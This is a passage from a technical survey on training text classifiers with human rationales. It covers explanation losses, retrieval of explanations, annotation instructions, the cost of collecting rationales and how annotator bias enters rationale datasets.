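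λ also has to be chosen carefully. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of the explanation loss. On film reviews averaging 489 tokens (words or parts of words), the squared-error version started at about 0.0000008 because the importance assigned to each token was so small. With λ set to 1, such a loss would have practically no effect. The researchers rescaled the two losses to the same size before searching for λ, and the best values still varied widely with the loss and the amount of training data. They also note that ER-Test, an earlier comparison of such losses, found significant out-of-distribution gains only with mean absolute error.

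### Retrieving explanations written for other examples

Hase and Bansal thought explanations were most promising as model inputs, and they invented a task to test the idea. Each example is a sequence of 20 integers. One sequence begins with 962 and 1. The number 962 stands for a hidden rule involving 80, 40, 17 and 27, and the 1 means that only the first two matter. The label is 1 if the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. If the second number were 2, the label would depend on the 17s and 27s instead. The explanation is the list 962, 80, 40, 17, 27. The training data had 5,000 sequences and 500 rules, so ten sequences shared each explanation.

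Without explanations, RoBERTa labelled about 62% of the test sequences correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then added a retrieval model, which found relevant explanations from the training data and attached them to the sequence. Accuracy rose above 95%, and to about 98% in the best version. Training without explanations on ten times as many sequences gave only 87%.

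The method brought no significant gain on three real datasets. With all the e-SNLI training data, accuracy was 91.06% without retrieved explanations and 91.41% with them, a difference within the margin of error. In the other two datasets, TACRED and SemEval, the task is to identify how two people or things in a sentence are related. TACRED had only 169 explanations and SemEval only 203, which might account for the lack of gain there, but e-SNLI had one for every training pair. Doubling the labeled TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples did raise accuracy, by 1.28 percentage points.

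The invented task was unusually well suited to explanations. Each explanation contained facts that the model could hardly work out from the sequence and that also applied to other sequences. The number at the start of each sequence made the right explanation easy to find, and when the researchers removed it, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. By contrast, one e-SNLI annotator explained a label by writing "Not all babies are blonde." RoBERTa probably had little to learn from that explanation, which applies to few other pairs.

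Hase and Bansal list six conditions for retrieval to work. An explanation must add information, be relevant to other examples, be easy to find, and be one that the classifier can learn to interpret. The classifier and the retrieval model must also each work reasonably well before the other starts learning from it. They conclude that the real datasets fail at least one of these conditions, but they don't establish which.

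One experiment suggests that explanations may not steer a model away from shortcuts. In its training data, the relevant pair of numbers and the irrelevant pair always pointed to the same label. Explanations didn't make the model choose the relevant pair more often, and even an explanation that listed only the relevant pair left accuracy at around 75%. The model treated that explanation as two more numbers at the end of a sequence, where a person would have read it as an instruction to count those two numbers.

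### Which rationales improve accuracy

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) looked for differences between useful and useless highlights. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt into a classifier. In their system, an extractor selects words and a predictor uses the selection to label the text. Under plain supervision, the extractor learns to select exactly what annotators highlighted, and the predictor receives only the selected words.

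| Dataset | BERT without rationales | Plain supervision | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Plain supervision made two of the three models less accurate, although the highlights contained useful information. On MultiRC, a BERT model trained on full texts reached 74% accuracy when it read only the human highlights. The extractor's mistakes seem to account for much of the difference. To find out which mistakes matter, the researchers deliberately damaged the human highlights. The advantage over the full text lasted until they removed about 40% of the highlighted words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. It is therefore better for an extractor to select too much than too little, and the same probably applies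 to annotators whose highlights will train it.

The best version for MultiRC penalized missed words more heavily, selected whole sentences, and marked words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones. Because this marking lets the predictor read every word, the selection no longer guarantees which words it used. The gains were significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. They are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of 72 variants for each of the first two datasets and the best of 36 for e-SNLI.

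Some human highlights misled the model. For 26% of MultiRC examples, BERT gave the wrong answer when it read only the highlight, and in about a quarter of these cases, it would have been right with the full text. When Carton and colleagues left such highlights out of training, accuracy stayed about the same on MultiRC and fell on the other two datasets. They suggest that the extractor may have had too few examples left to learn from.

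Human highlights in e-SNLI can leak the label. Annotators followed different highlighting instructions for different labels, so the pattern of marked words can give away the answer regardless of what the words mean. A model trained on these highlights reached nearly 100% accuracy when given human highlights at test time. Anyone collecting highlights for training should use the same instructions for every label where the task allows it.

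### How people judge the resulting explanations

Training on rationales seems to produce models that give convincing explanations. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared two small neural networks on the same film reviews. Both gave each sentence a weight and classified the review from the weighted sentences. One learned the weights from human highlights, and the other learned them from the labels alone. The network trained on highlights was slightly more accurate, at 90.0% against 88.5%.

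Crowdworkers then saw two copies of a review, each with the three sentences that one of the networks had weighted most heavily, and chose the copy that better supported the label. Across 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, the workers preferred the sentences from the network trained on highlights for 43% and those from the other network for 20%, and rated the two as equal for 36%. The network trained on highlights gave the most weight to sentences of opinion, such as one calling the performances "absolutely breathtaking", while the other often gave the most weight to sentences about the plot.

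These judgements measure only plausibility. When both networks were wrong, the one trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label. The other network more often picked sentences that supported the correct label, which might have alerted a reader to the mistake. The comparison covers at most 20 reviews, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the earlier concern that plausible explanations make errors harder to notice.

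### Whether the gains come from better reasons

Higher accuracy after explanation regularisation does not prove that the model now relies on the words people marked. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether it does, using several attribution methods. They trained a relative of RoBERTa to classify short extracts from film reviews, using highlights derived by rule from existing human annotations. For each method, they calculated how often a highlighted word received a higher attribution score than an unhighlighted one. Chance would give a result of 50.

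| Attribution method | No explanation loss | Ordinary loss on last-layer attention | Close match required on attention across all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention across all layers | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

Applying the ordinary loss to last-layer attention raised that attention's score from 35.6 to 78.6. The score for ALTI, which tracks how information mixes across layers, rose a little, and the other scores barely moved. Training had changed attention in the last layer but left the rest of the network's computation much the same. This is possible because earlier layers mix information between words. By the last layer, the position for "tedious" may also hold information about "Marlow", so attention to "tedious" doesn't mean that the network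 has stopped using the director's name.

Performance on out-of-distribution tests improved nonetheless. F1, which combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms, rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on a set of full-length film reviews and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp reviews of businesses. Much of the improvement came from fewer bad training runs.

To make the network rely on the highlighted words, Ferreira and colleagues required attention across all layers to match the highlights closely, which makes the loss harder to satisfy superficially. Every attribution score rose, as the last column of the table shows. But in this experiment, greater reliance on the highlighted words made the classifier worse, with F1 falling to 89.6 on the full-length film reviews and 92.4 on Yelp, below the network trained with no explanation loss.

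Herrewijnen and colleagues tested whether highlighting random words could produce the same improvement as human highlights, a possibility earlier studies had overlooked. They replaced the human highlights with the same number of randomly chosen words, preferably ones no annotator had marked. With 500 film reviews, BERT scored an F1 of 0.74 without an explanation loss. One version of the loss raised this to 0.92 with either human highlights or random words. Under other versions, human highlights sometimes scored higher and random words sometimes did. The gains were usually largest with only 100 or 200 training examples.

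Their explanation is that the extra loss acts as noise, which stops a network from memorising a small training set. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could fit them only by memorising. The ordinary models soon began to do so, but the models with an explanation loss did not, and it made little difference whether their highlights were human or random. Anyone who reports a gain from human highlights should therefore repeat the training with random ones. This control requires no extra annotation and shows how much of the gain depends on what people marked.

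Human highlights did have a clear advantage over random words when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in three-quarters of 500 training reviews so that positive ones used exclamation marks and negative ones used question marks. BERT learned to rely on the punctuation, and its F1 on unaltered reviews was only 0.55. With the squared-error loss, human highlights raised it to 0.83 and random words to 0.57. But BERT still scored almost zero when the researchers swapped the punctuation marks in the test reviews so that they pointed to the wrong label. On that test, DeBERTa, a newer model, went from 0.05 to 0.37 with human highlights and the absolute-error loss, and to 0.20 with random words.

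This differs from the integer task, in which explanations didn't help the model choose between two equally good clues. There the model had to learn from labels what an explanation meant, whereas explanation regularisation builds into the loss the assumption that unmarked words, including the punctuation, should matter less. Human highlights are therefore most likely to be worth their cost when a developer knows or suspects that the training data contains a shortcut that annotators won't mark.

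Training a classifier to give more plausible explanations can lower its accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, trained classifiers to give the correct label a higher score for a human highlight than for random words from the same text. They varied the weight of this goal to produce a range of classifiers, then picked the best compromise between accuracy and plausibility. In distinguishing hate speech from normal posts, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy and gained 1.1 points in agreement with human highlights. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies lost 9.35 points of accuracy and gained 6.96 in agreement. On film reviews, the simpler classifier improved slightly on both measures. The researchers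 chose each compromise by eye from the test results, so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that pursuing plausibility is ethically doubtful because it means trying to convince users, perhaps with unfaithful reasons. Resck and colleagues reply that they change the model's reasoning and leave the explanation method alone. This is a good reply if the reasoning changes, but their evidence that it does is mixed. In DistilBERT, the words that the explanation ranked highest became better at supporting the label on their own, but deleting them reduced the model's confidence slightly less than before. Their method trains the classifier on highlights without the surrounding text, so the classifier may just have become better at reading fragments.

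### What is known about current language models

All the training results above come from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Even the largest, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are much smaller than current language models. None of these studies shows what happens when a developer trains a large language model on human rationales. Explanations failed as training targets, but that result may not carry over to a language model that writes its reasons before its answer, because it also uses those reasons as inputs.

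Hase and Bansal expected two opposing trends as models grew. Larger models would know more, so explanations would add less, but these models would also understand explanations better. Putting explanations in prompts is a partial test of these expectations, since the model reads them without any training.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave four language models prompts containing six solved examples, with or without an explanation for each. Two of the datasets had human explanations. On e-SNLI, average accuracy was 0.724 without explanations and 0.726 with human ones. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it was 0.791 without explanations and 0.773 with human ones. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The models were GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama and a small Mistral model,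 all released in 2024 and far weaker than today's best models.

The content of the explanations could affect the models' accuracy. With a different choice of examples, human explanations gave an accuracy of 0.762 on e-SNLI, which fell by 0.106 when Dhaini and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each was paired with the wrong example. The same shuffle made no difference on ECQA. When they used model-written explanations from a different dataset, accuracy fell on all six datasets they tested. A mismatched explanation can therefore lower accuracy more than a correct one raises it, so a developer who adds human rationales to a prompt should check that each belongs to its example and compare the results with those from the same prompt without rationales.

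## Collecting rationales: procedure, cost and return

Annotators rarely produce the kind of rationale a training method needs unless someone asks for it in the right way. Small differences in the instructions, and in who follows them, can change the data a good deal. Yet Wiegreffe and Marasović found that researchers who collect highlights typically summarise their instructions to annotators instead of publishing them.

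### Starting with a pilot

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend asking a few people to explain some examples however they like before writing any instructions, because this shows whether explanations for the task have a natural structure. Camburu and colleagues considered formulaic explanations in e-SNLI uninformative and filtered out those matching 56 templates. The remaining explanations still largely followed 28 templates, each tied to one label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. The team later called this a natural consequence of the task. If a pilot reveals such a pattern, annotators can fill in the blanks in a template, which should be quicker than writing a free sentence and easier to check.

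A pilot also gives a first measurement of how long each rationale takes. Researchers who only guess can end up paying annotators far less than they intended.

### How instructions change what people mark

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested the effect of instructions directly. They chose 100 short film reviews and 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the correct answer to each and marked the important words, with three workers per item. The instructions varied:

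- Some asked for "words" and others for "parts" of the text that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it.
- Some came with four worked examples, which marked either single telling words or whole phrases.
- One gave a test to apply to each word: mark it if removing it would lower your confidence in the answer.

Swapping "words" for "parts", or "support" for "critical for predicting", made no consistent difference. Workers marked significantly more text if their worked examples showed whole phrases rather than single words. The removal test produced the shortest highlights, with the fewest function words such as "the" and "is". If a review calls a film "one of the best films of the year" and "a psychological masterpiece", the phrase examples encourage workers to mark both phrases in full, while the removal test might lead them to mark only "best" and "masterpiece".

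The worked examples didn't increase agreement among workers, though the removal test did on some of the data. Some explanation methods also scored better against highlights collected with particular instructions, so rewording the instructions can change which method looks most plausible.

If a review contains both "boring" and "tedious", removing either one leaves the verdict clear, so a careful worker applying the removal test may mark neither. A loss that treats unmarked words as irrelevant would then teach the model to ignore both.

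Asking annotators for comprehensive highlights avoids this but makes the highlights much longer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark made from seven datasets with human highlights, collected comprehensive highlights for some texts whose original annotators had marked only enough to support the label. The share of marked text rose from 7–9% to 19% in film reviews and from 1.4% to 4.5% in articles reporting clinical trials, where annotators marked about five passages per question instead of one or two.

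It is hard to tell afterwards which kind of highlight a dataset contains. Carton and colleagues expected the highlights in FEVER to be incomplete, while DeYoung and colleagues classed them as more or less comprehensive. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore advise researchers to publish the exact instructions, or at least a screenshot of what annotators saw.

What annotators do just before they start can also affect their rationales. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, recruited 104 people to judge how harmful ambiguous social media posts were and to explain each judgement in at least 50 words. Some first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic. The researchers classified 240 of the rationales. Among those written without the conversation, 41% relied only on the literal wording of the post, compared with 13% of those written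 after it. The 240 rationales came from only 24 people, but a developer who changes a task's introduction partway through should expect the rationales to change too.

### Choosing and training annotators

Crowdsourcing platforms' worker ratings are a poor guide to who will do the job well. Chiang and Lee recruited workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters had accepted. Among workers with rates above 80%, about 17% of the highlights for the multiple-choice questions were empty, although the instructions warned against this. Among those with rates above 95%, about 1.7% were empty. But at every level, some workers marked only the first word or random function words and punctuation, as did some with "Master" status, which the platform awards for consistent success. Chiang and Lee eventually selected reliable workers themselves.

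A better approach is to test people on the task itself. DeYoung and colleagues had each film-review annotator mark six reviews and compared the results with their own. The medical professionals who annotated the clinical articles first had to pass a pilot of three articles. Wiegreffe and Marasović add that annotators need to understand the labels before they can explain them. Someone who doesn't know what "neutral" means in natural language inference can't say why a pair of sentences is neutral. For complex linguistic tasks, researchers have trained crowdworkers intensively and given them personal feedback, but qualification tests and occasional questions with known answers cost less.

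One careless worker can add many bad explanations to a dataset. In CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for questions about everyday knowledge, "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 different questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single annotator probably wrote all of them. Capping the number of items per person limits this harm. It also makes it harder for a model to learn individual annotators' habits, which can happen when there is only one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples.

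Annotators can now also ask a language model to write their explanations, in which case the developer pays human rates for machine-written rationales. Munir and her co-authors asked participants to use their own words, disabled pasting and relied on the recruitment platform to screen out suspiciously fast submissions. Annotators could still retype a model's answer, so it is worth reading a sample of the rationales.

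### Taking the label and the reason from the same person

Many developers already have labels and ask annotators only for the reasons. An annotator who doubts a label must still justify it, and Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that the explanation may be only a guess. They recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person. If that isn't possible, the developer can at least ask whether the annotator agrees with the label.

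In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tried both arrangements on short film reviews. Workers' highlights overlapped at a rate of 0.78 when the researchers supplied the label and 0.66 when the workers chose it. People who have to justify the same label will naturally mark similar words, so the higher figure may hide real disagreement about the review and may not be a good reason to supply the label.

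### Collecting several rationales for each item

If an item has more than one good explanation and the dataset contains only one, a model that gives a different good one will score badly. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore recommend collecting several explanations per item whenever the task is subjective or allows more than one correct explanation.

The developer then has to decide how to combine the annotators' highlights. A majority vote on each word is simple but fails when the text is repetitive. If a review contains three damning phrases and three annotators each mark a different one, no phrase gets two votes and the combined highlight is empty. The developer can avoid this by scoring each word by the share of annotators who marked it, or by keeping the highlights separate.

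Researchers often report agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. DeYoung and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values from 0.62 to 0.85 on six of their seven datasets. Some of these values are slightly too high because the researchers compared each annotator with a majority that included that annotator. They have no agreement figure for the seventh dataset, which consists of clinical articles. They bought only one set of highlights per article and trusted the annotators' expertise, so nobody knows how consistent these rationales are, though they are the most expensive in the benchmark.

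Low agreement isn't always a fault. Agreement in the social media study was close to chance, but the researchers had deliberately chosen posts that people with different experiences would read differently.

### Judging and editing

A simple way to check a highlight is to see whether another person can use it. *PALRACE* (2021) describes a reading-comprehension dataset in which 179 Chinese students marked at most five words per passage that helped to answer a question. At least a week later, students saw the questions again, with every unmarked word in the passage hidden behind a row of z's, and tried to answer them. This tests sufficiency. A developer could test comprehensiveness by hiding the marked words instead and checking whether people can still answer. The students' highlights would often fail that test, because five words can't cover all the evidence in a long passage.

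Some researchers who collect written explanations have a second group of workers rate them, then discard those with low ratings. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest having the second group edit the explanations as well. They expect editing to remove errors, add variety and reduce the influence of individual writers' habits. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of annotation. For example, when researchers had people edit hypotheses for natural language inference instead of writing them from scratch, the data contained fewer of the patterns that models use as shortcuts. The rejected or unedited versions are also useful as examples of bad explanations.

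Skipping this step can leave errors in a dataset. One team built a dataset of explanations about images by replacing each premise in e-SNLI with the photograph it originally described. This introduced a significant number of errors, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had never seen the photographs. For instance, if the photograph of the race dog showed a yard beside the track, the label and the explanation would both be wrong. The team re-annotated the neutral pairs used for validation and testing, but Wiegreffe and Marasović report complaints that the training data are still poor.

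### What rationales cost

The cost of a set of rationales is roughly

cost = items × annotators per item × hours per rationale × hourly wage + quality control

Quality control includes the pilot, training, tests, judging, editing and any work that the developer pays for and then throws away.

DeYoung and colleagues reported times and prices for comprehensive highlights on three kinds of text. The prices are from 2019, so they are more useful for comparing tasks than for setting a budget today. The last column scales them to 10,000 items with one rationale each and no quality control.

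| Text | Annotators | Minutes per rationale | Price per rationale | 10,000 rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Fluent English speakers hired at $8.50 an hour | 5 | $0.71 | 830 hours, $7,100 |
| Wikipedia passages with yes/no questions (BoolQ) | Experienced Mechanical Turk workers | 21 | $1.50 | 3,500 hours, $15,000 |
| Clinical trial articles | Medical professionals | 31 | $13 | 5,170 hours, $130,000 |

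Collecting one rationale for each of 10,000 clinical articles, at 31 minutes per article, would take about 5,170 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person. At an effective wage of about $25 an hour, using three annotators per article would cost $390,000. Having a second professional spend ten minutes checking each rationale would add about $42,000 for every 10,000 rationales. At $100 an hour, collecting even one rationale per article would cost $517,000 in total.

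A clinical rationale cost about 18 times as much as a film-review rationale, mainly because clinical articles are about six times as long, averaging 4,761 tokens in the benchmark against 774 for film reviews. The professionals who annotated the articles also earned about three times as much per hour. If the annotated texts were of typical length, both groups of annotators took about six and a half minutes per thousand tokens. A developer who can pick out the relevant section of each article in advance could therefore save a good deal of money, provided that section contains the evidence.

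The BoolQ price is too low to use as a guide because the passages took longer than DeYoung and colleagues had expected. At 21 minutes each, workers earned only about $4.30 an hour. Joshi and colleagues also underpaid. They meant to pay at least $16 an hour but set their prices from rough guesses, at $0.25 for a label, $0.30 for a highlight and $0.35 for both. At the times they later measured, workers earned about $6.40, $9.80 and $4.80 an hour. Paying $16 an hour would have cost about $0.62 for a label, $0.49 for a highlight and $1.17 for both.

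Munir and colleagues give a more recent price for written rationales. In 2026, they paid participants 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. Without the chatbot conversation, the median participant took 43.8 minutes to judge and explain ten posts, including the introduction and a closing reflection, which works out to about CAD 1.10 to 1.46 per post. With the conversation, the median session took 51.4 minutes. The participants were crowdworkers explaining their own reactions to short posts, so this price is a poor guide to what a doctor or lawyer would charge for a rationale now.

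### Why the cost recurs

A rationale for one example rarely helps with another. For instance, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" explains one pair of sentences but not the next. Training annotators and piloting the task cost less per item as a dataset grows, but the annotator still has to read every text. The same is true when people check a reasoning trace step by step, with each step counting as an item.

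The developer also has to pay again when the task changes. Suppose the professionals have marked the sentences that show whether a drug lowered blood pressure, and the developer now wants to know whether the drug was safe. The evidence for that is in different sentences of the same articles, so someone has to read all 10,000 again. Even a change in training method can require another round of annotation, if the new method needs comprehensive highlights and the existing ones are incomplete.

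For some tasks, no budget can buy good rationales because nobody can explain the answers well. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite detecting deception and predicting whether an offender will reoffend, which people may struggle to explain even after intensive training. The labels for reoffending can still be reliable, since court records show who was convicted again. But a rationale from someone who can't predict reoffending is only a theory, so training on 10,000 of them would teach the model what people believe about offenders.

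### What highlights return on unfamiliar data

Joshi and colleagues provide the most detailed test of what this spending achieves. They used explanation regularisation to train BigBird, a relative of BERT that can read longer texts, and tested it on data unlike its training data. For sentiment, they trained it on short film reviews and tested it on long film reviews and on Amazon and Yelp reviews of products and restaurants respectively. They also used contrast sets, in which people make small edits to a test example that change its meaning. A model is consistent on an example if it labels the original and every edited version correctly.

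The researchers compared three ways of measuring word importance and six versions of the explanation loss. The table shows results for one combination, input × gradient (roughly, how sensitive the output is to each word) with mean absolute error as the loss. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Test | No highlights | All training reviews highlighted | Word list | Chosen 5% highlighted | Random 15% highlighted |
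|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, accuracy | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.5% | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Amazon, accuracy | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Yelp, accuracy | 92.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 90.8% |
| Long film reviews, accuracy | 89.8% | 95.5% | 95.8% | 96.5% | 86.2% |
| Contrast sets, consistency | 73.9% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 81.6% | 76.2% |

Highlights made practically no difference on new reviews from the training dataset, but they improved results on unfamiliar data. Accuracy rose most on long film reviews, from 89.8% to 95.5%, and consistency on contrast sets rose from 73.9% to 81.5%. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the same source would miss these gains and conclude that the highlights weren't worth paying for.

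Part of the gain came from avoiding bad training runs, as Ferreira and colleagues also found. Across the three runs, the standard deviation of accuracy on long film reviews was 6.8 points without highlights and 1.3 with them.

The results for natural language inference were similar but more mixed. For a model trained on e-SNLI, the same combination raised F1 on a different inference dataset from 46.2 to 52.4, and the best combination raised it to 55.3. Consistency on contrast sets hardly changed, at 16.8% without highlights and 17.5% with them.

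The gains also depend heavily on the method. One version, which used a separate trained component to measure importance, cut accuracy on long film reviews to 74.7%. Joshi and colleagues suspect this component did poorly because they hadn't trained it to be faithful. They also didn't compare human highlights with random words. Herrewijnen and colleagues later found that random words could reproduce much of the benefit on small training sets, so some of the gains in the table may come from adding an extra loss of any kind.

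### Word lists instead of annotated examples

The highlights described so far are instance-level rationales, which people annotate separately for each example. A task-level rationale is one rule or word list that applies to every example. For sentiment, Joshi and colleagues combined two existing dictionaries of emotional words and phrases into a list of about 170,000 entries, after dropping 136 that the dictionaries disagreed about. A program then marked every listed word in every training review. In "Marlow directs tedious films", it would mark only "tedious". About 93% of the training reviews contained at least one listed word.

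The list did about as well as individual highlights on the three unfamiliar review datasets and slightly better on contrast sets. Joshi and colleagues think this is because the list contains general knowledge about sentiment, whereas highlights also contain details specific to the training reviews. Because the dictionaries already existed, marking another 10,000 reviews would cost almost nothing.

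The list did worse on functional tests, which use artificial sentences to check particular skills, such as handling negation or ignoring typing errors. Of six versions trained with the word list, only one had a lower average failure rate than a model trained without rationales. A list ignores context, so it would mark "boring" the same way in "never boring". It also suits some tasks better than others. For example, "track" and "yard" conflict in the race dog pair, but no general list of contradictory words would include them.

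Lists can also mark words that a model should ignore. Hate-speech classifiers often label harmless posts as hateful because they mention a group, with words such as "Muslim" or "gay". Joshi and colleagues trained a classifier to give such words less importance, using five versions of the loss. They measured bias by adding up the differences between the classifier's false-alarm rate for posts mentioning each group and its overall rate. Four of the five versions increased this total on all three datasets. The least strict version, which only requires important words to score higher than unimportant ones, reduced it, from 1.11 to 0.56 on the dataset used for training. A developer who uses a list to remove a bias should therefore measure that bias afterwards, because training with the list may make it worse.

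### Highlighting part of the data

If no suitable list exists, a developer can save money by highlighting only some of the training examples. Joshi and colleagues tried highlighting 5%, 15% and 50% of them, and compared five ways of choosing which ones. The most successful method used a model trained without highlights to pick the reviews in which even the most important words had low scores, meaning that the model wasn't relying strongly on any particular word.

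With this method, highlighting 5% of the reviews, or about 350, gave results close to highlighting all of them. On all three unfamiliar review datasets, highlighting a random 15% gave lower accuracy than highlighting none, though it gave slightly higher consistency on contrast sets. A 5% budget tended to do better than 15% or 50%, and Joshi and colleagues couldn't explain why. One possible factor is that they made highlighted reviews at least a third of each training batch, so with a 5% budget the model would have seen the same few highlighted reviews over and over.

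Budgeting for only 5% annotation based on this result would be risky. Only full annotation beat the model without highlights on the functional tests. A developer might also have trouble finding the best selection method. On validation data from the same source as the training reviews, random selection scored highest at 5%, and the most successful method came second to last. Comparing selection methods therefore requires some validation data from a source not used in training.

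### Spending the same time on highlights or labels

Highlights and labels are paid for from the same budget. Joshi and colleagues timed workers on 200 short film reviews. On average, workers took 141 seconds to label a review, 110 seconds to highlight one when the label was supplied, and 263 seconds to do both. Doing both took 1.9 times as long as labelling alone, which is close to most of the ratios that Zaidan and colleagues measured in 2007. It also took slightly longer than the two separate tasks combined, so these workers apparently saved no time by finding reasons while they labelled.

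The researchers started with 1,000 labelled reviews and used these times to calculate how many labels or highlights each extra hour would produce. They then drew that many from the existing dataset. On unfamiliar reviews, 30 minutes of highlighting gave about the same average accuracy as 24 hours of labelling.

This ratio is striking, but the evidence for it is thin. It compares 16 highlights, which take 30 minutes to collect, with 615 labels, which take 24 hours. The comparison was also made at roughly the point where extra labels had only just begun to help noticeably. On contrast sets, the early differences were small and unstable. Consistency was 71.8% before any extra annotation.

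| Extra time | New labelled reviews | Highlights on existing reviews | New reviews with labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 68.7% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| 5 hours | 71.6% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| 24 hours | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

In the last column, consistency fell by more than six points when 30 minutes of work added seven reviews. Seven reviews among more than a thousand could hardly have caused that, so most of the fall must be random variation between training runs. The differences between 30 minutes of highlights, 24 hours of labels and no extra work are much smaller than this fall.

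The times are also uncertain. Chiang and Lee's workers took between 27 and 71 seconds on average to highlight similar reviews, compared with 110 seconds here. Developers should time their own annotators on both tasks before dividing a budget.

The results at 48 hours suggest that labels overtake highlights as the budget grows, and that new reviews with both labels and highlights do best. But highlighting was at a disadvantage because there were only 1,000 reviews to highlight, which takes about 31 hours at 110 seconds each. Someone with more labelled reviews could keep adding highlights for longer before having to spend the remaining budget on new reviews.

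## Checking which human biases the model has taken over

Human rationales reflect the habits and assumptions of the people who gave them. Many of these are harmless, such as a preference for marking whole phrases. A habit or assumption is a bias when it consistently favours an answer or a group of people for reasons the developer wouldn't accept. Bias can enter a set of rationales in several ways, and each leaves different traces in the data.

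### How bias enters the data

Models can take over human biases through the choice of annotators. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite research showing that annotators often overrate how offensive African-American English is. In a related dataset, 82% of the annotators said they were white, which Wiegreffe and Marasović consider a likely explanation. Highlights could strengthen this bias. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may mark an ordinary word as offensive, and explanation regularisation would then train the model to rely on that word.

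Hiring too few annotators, or letting a few write most of the explanations, turns their personal habits into patterns in the dataset. The 529 copies of "rivers flow trough valleys", probably the work of one annotator, make up almost 5% of the 10,962 explanations in CoS-E. A model trained on them would learn that this sentence is a fairly likely answer to any question. Counting duplicates reveals this error immediately, but a habit is much harder to find when the annotator words it differently each time.

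Such habits are a concern in e-SNLI too, where workers reportedly wrote an average of 860 explanations each. That average doesn't fit the reported 6,325 workers, because together they would have written over five million explanations. The dataset has about 600,000, which means about 700 workers if the average is right, or about 95 explanations per worker if the number of workers is right. Either way, a worker who assumed that every nurse was a woman could have repeated the assumption in dozens or hundreds of explanations.

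People who agree on an answer may notice different things. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) gives the example of a CoS-E question that asks where you would find people standing in a line outside. One person who answers "bus depot" might mark "people standing", while another who gives the same answer might mark "a line outside". If people from different backgrounds tend to mark different words, the choice of annotators affects which words the model learns to use.

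Another kind of bias arises when annotators have to justify a label that someone else chose. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab and had three workers label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. When the majority chose "hateful" or "offensive", workers highlighted the words that justified that label. The researchers tried to send each post back to the people who had labelled it, but this wasn't always possible.

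Suppose a post greets a friend with a word that is common in African-American English. Two workers take it for an insult and label the post "offensive", while a third knows the usage and chooses "normal". Anyone who has to justify the label "offensive" can only highlight the greeting, even if they think it harmless. Posts labelled "normal" have no highlights, so the dataset only contains reasons for taking offence.

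The last step, merging several highlights into one, can remove a minority's reasons. *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification* (Tsukamoto and Li) illustrates the usual methods with rows of ones and zeros. The example is easier to follow with words, as in this invented review: "Tedious, overlong, humourless film, and cruel." Annotator A marks "tedious", B marks "tedious", "overlong" and "humourless", and C marks "humourless" and "cruel".

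| Rule for merging | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep words that all three marked | Nothing |
| Keep words that at least two marked | tedious, humourless |
| Keep words that anyone marked | tedious, overlong, humourless, cruel |
| Score words by the share of annotators who marked them | tedious and humourless 0.67, overlong and cruel 0.33 |

If C is the only annotator from a community the film mocks, a majority vote discards the one reason the others were likely to miss.

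Tsukamoto and Li trained BERT on HateXplain with each rule. Accuracy was highest with the shares, at 69.7%, and lowest when they kept every marked word, at 67.6%. But keeping every marked word gave the closest match between the model's explanations and human highlights. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

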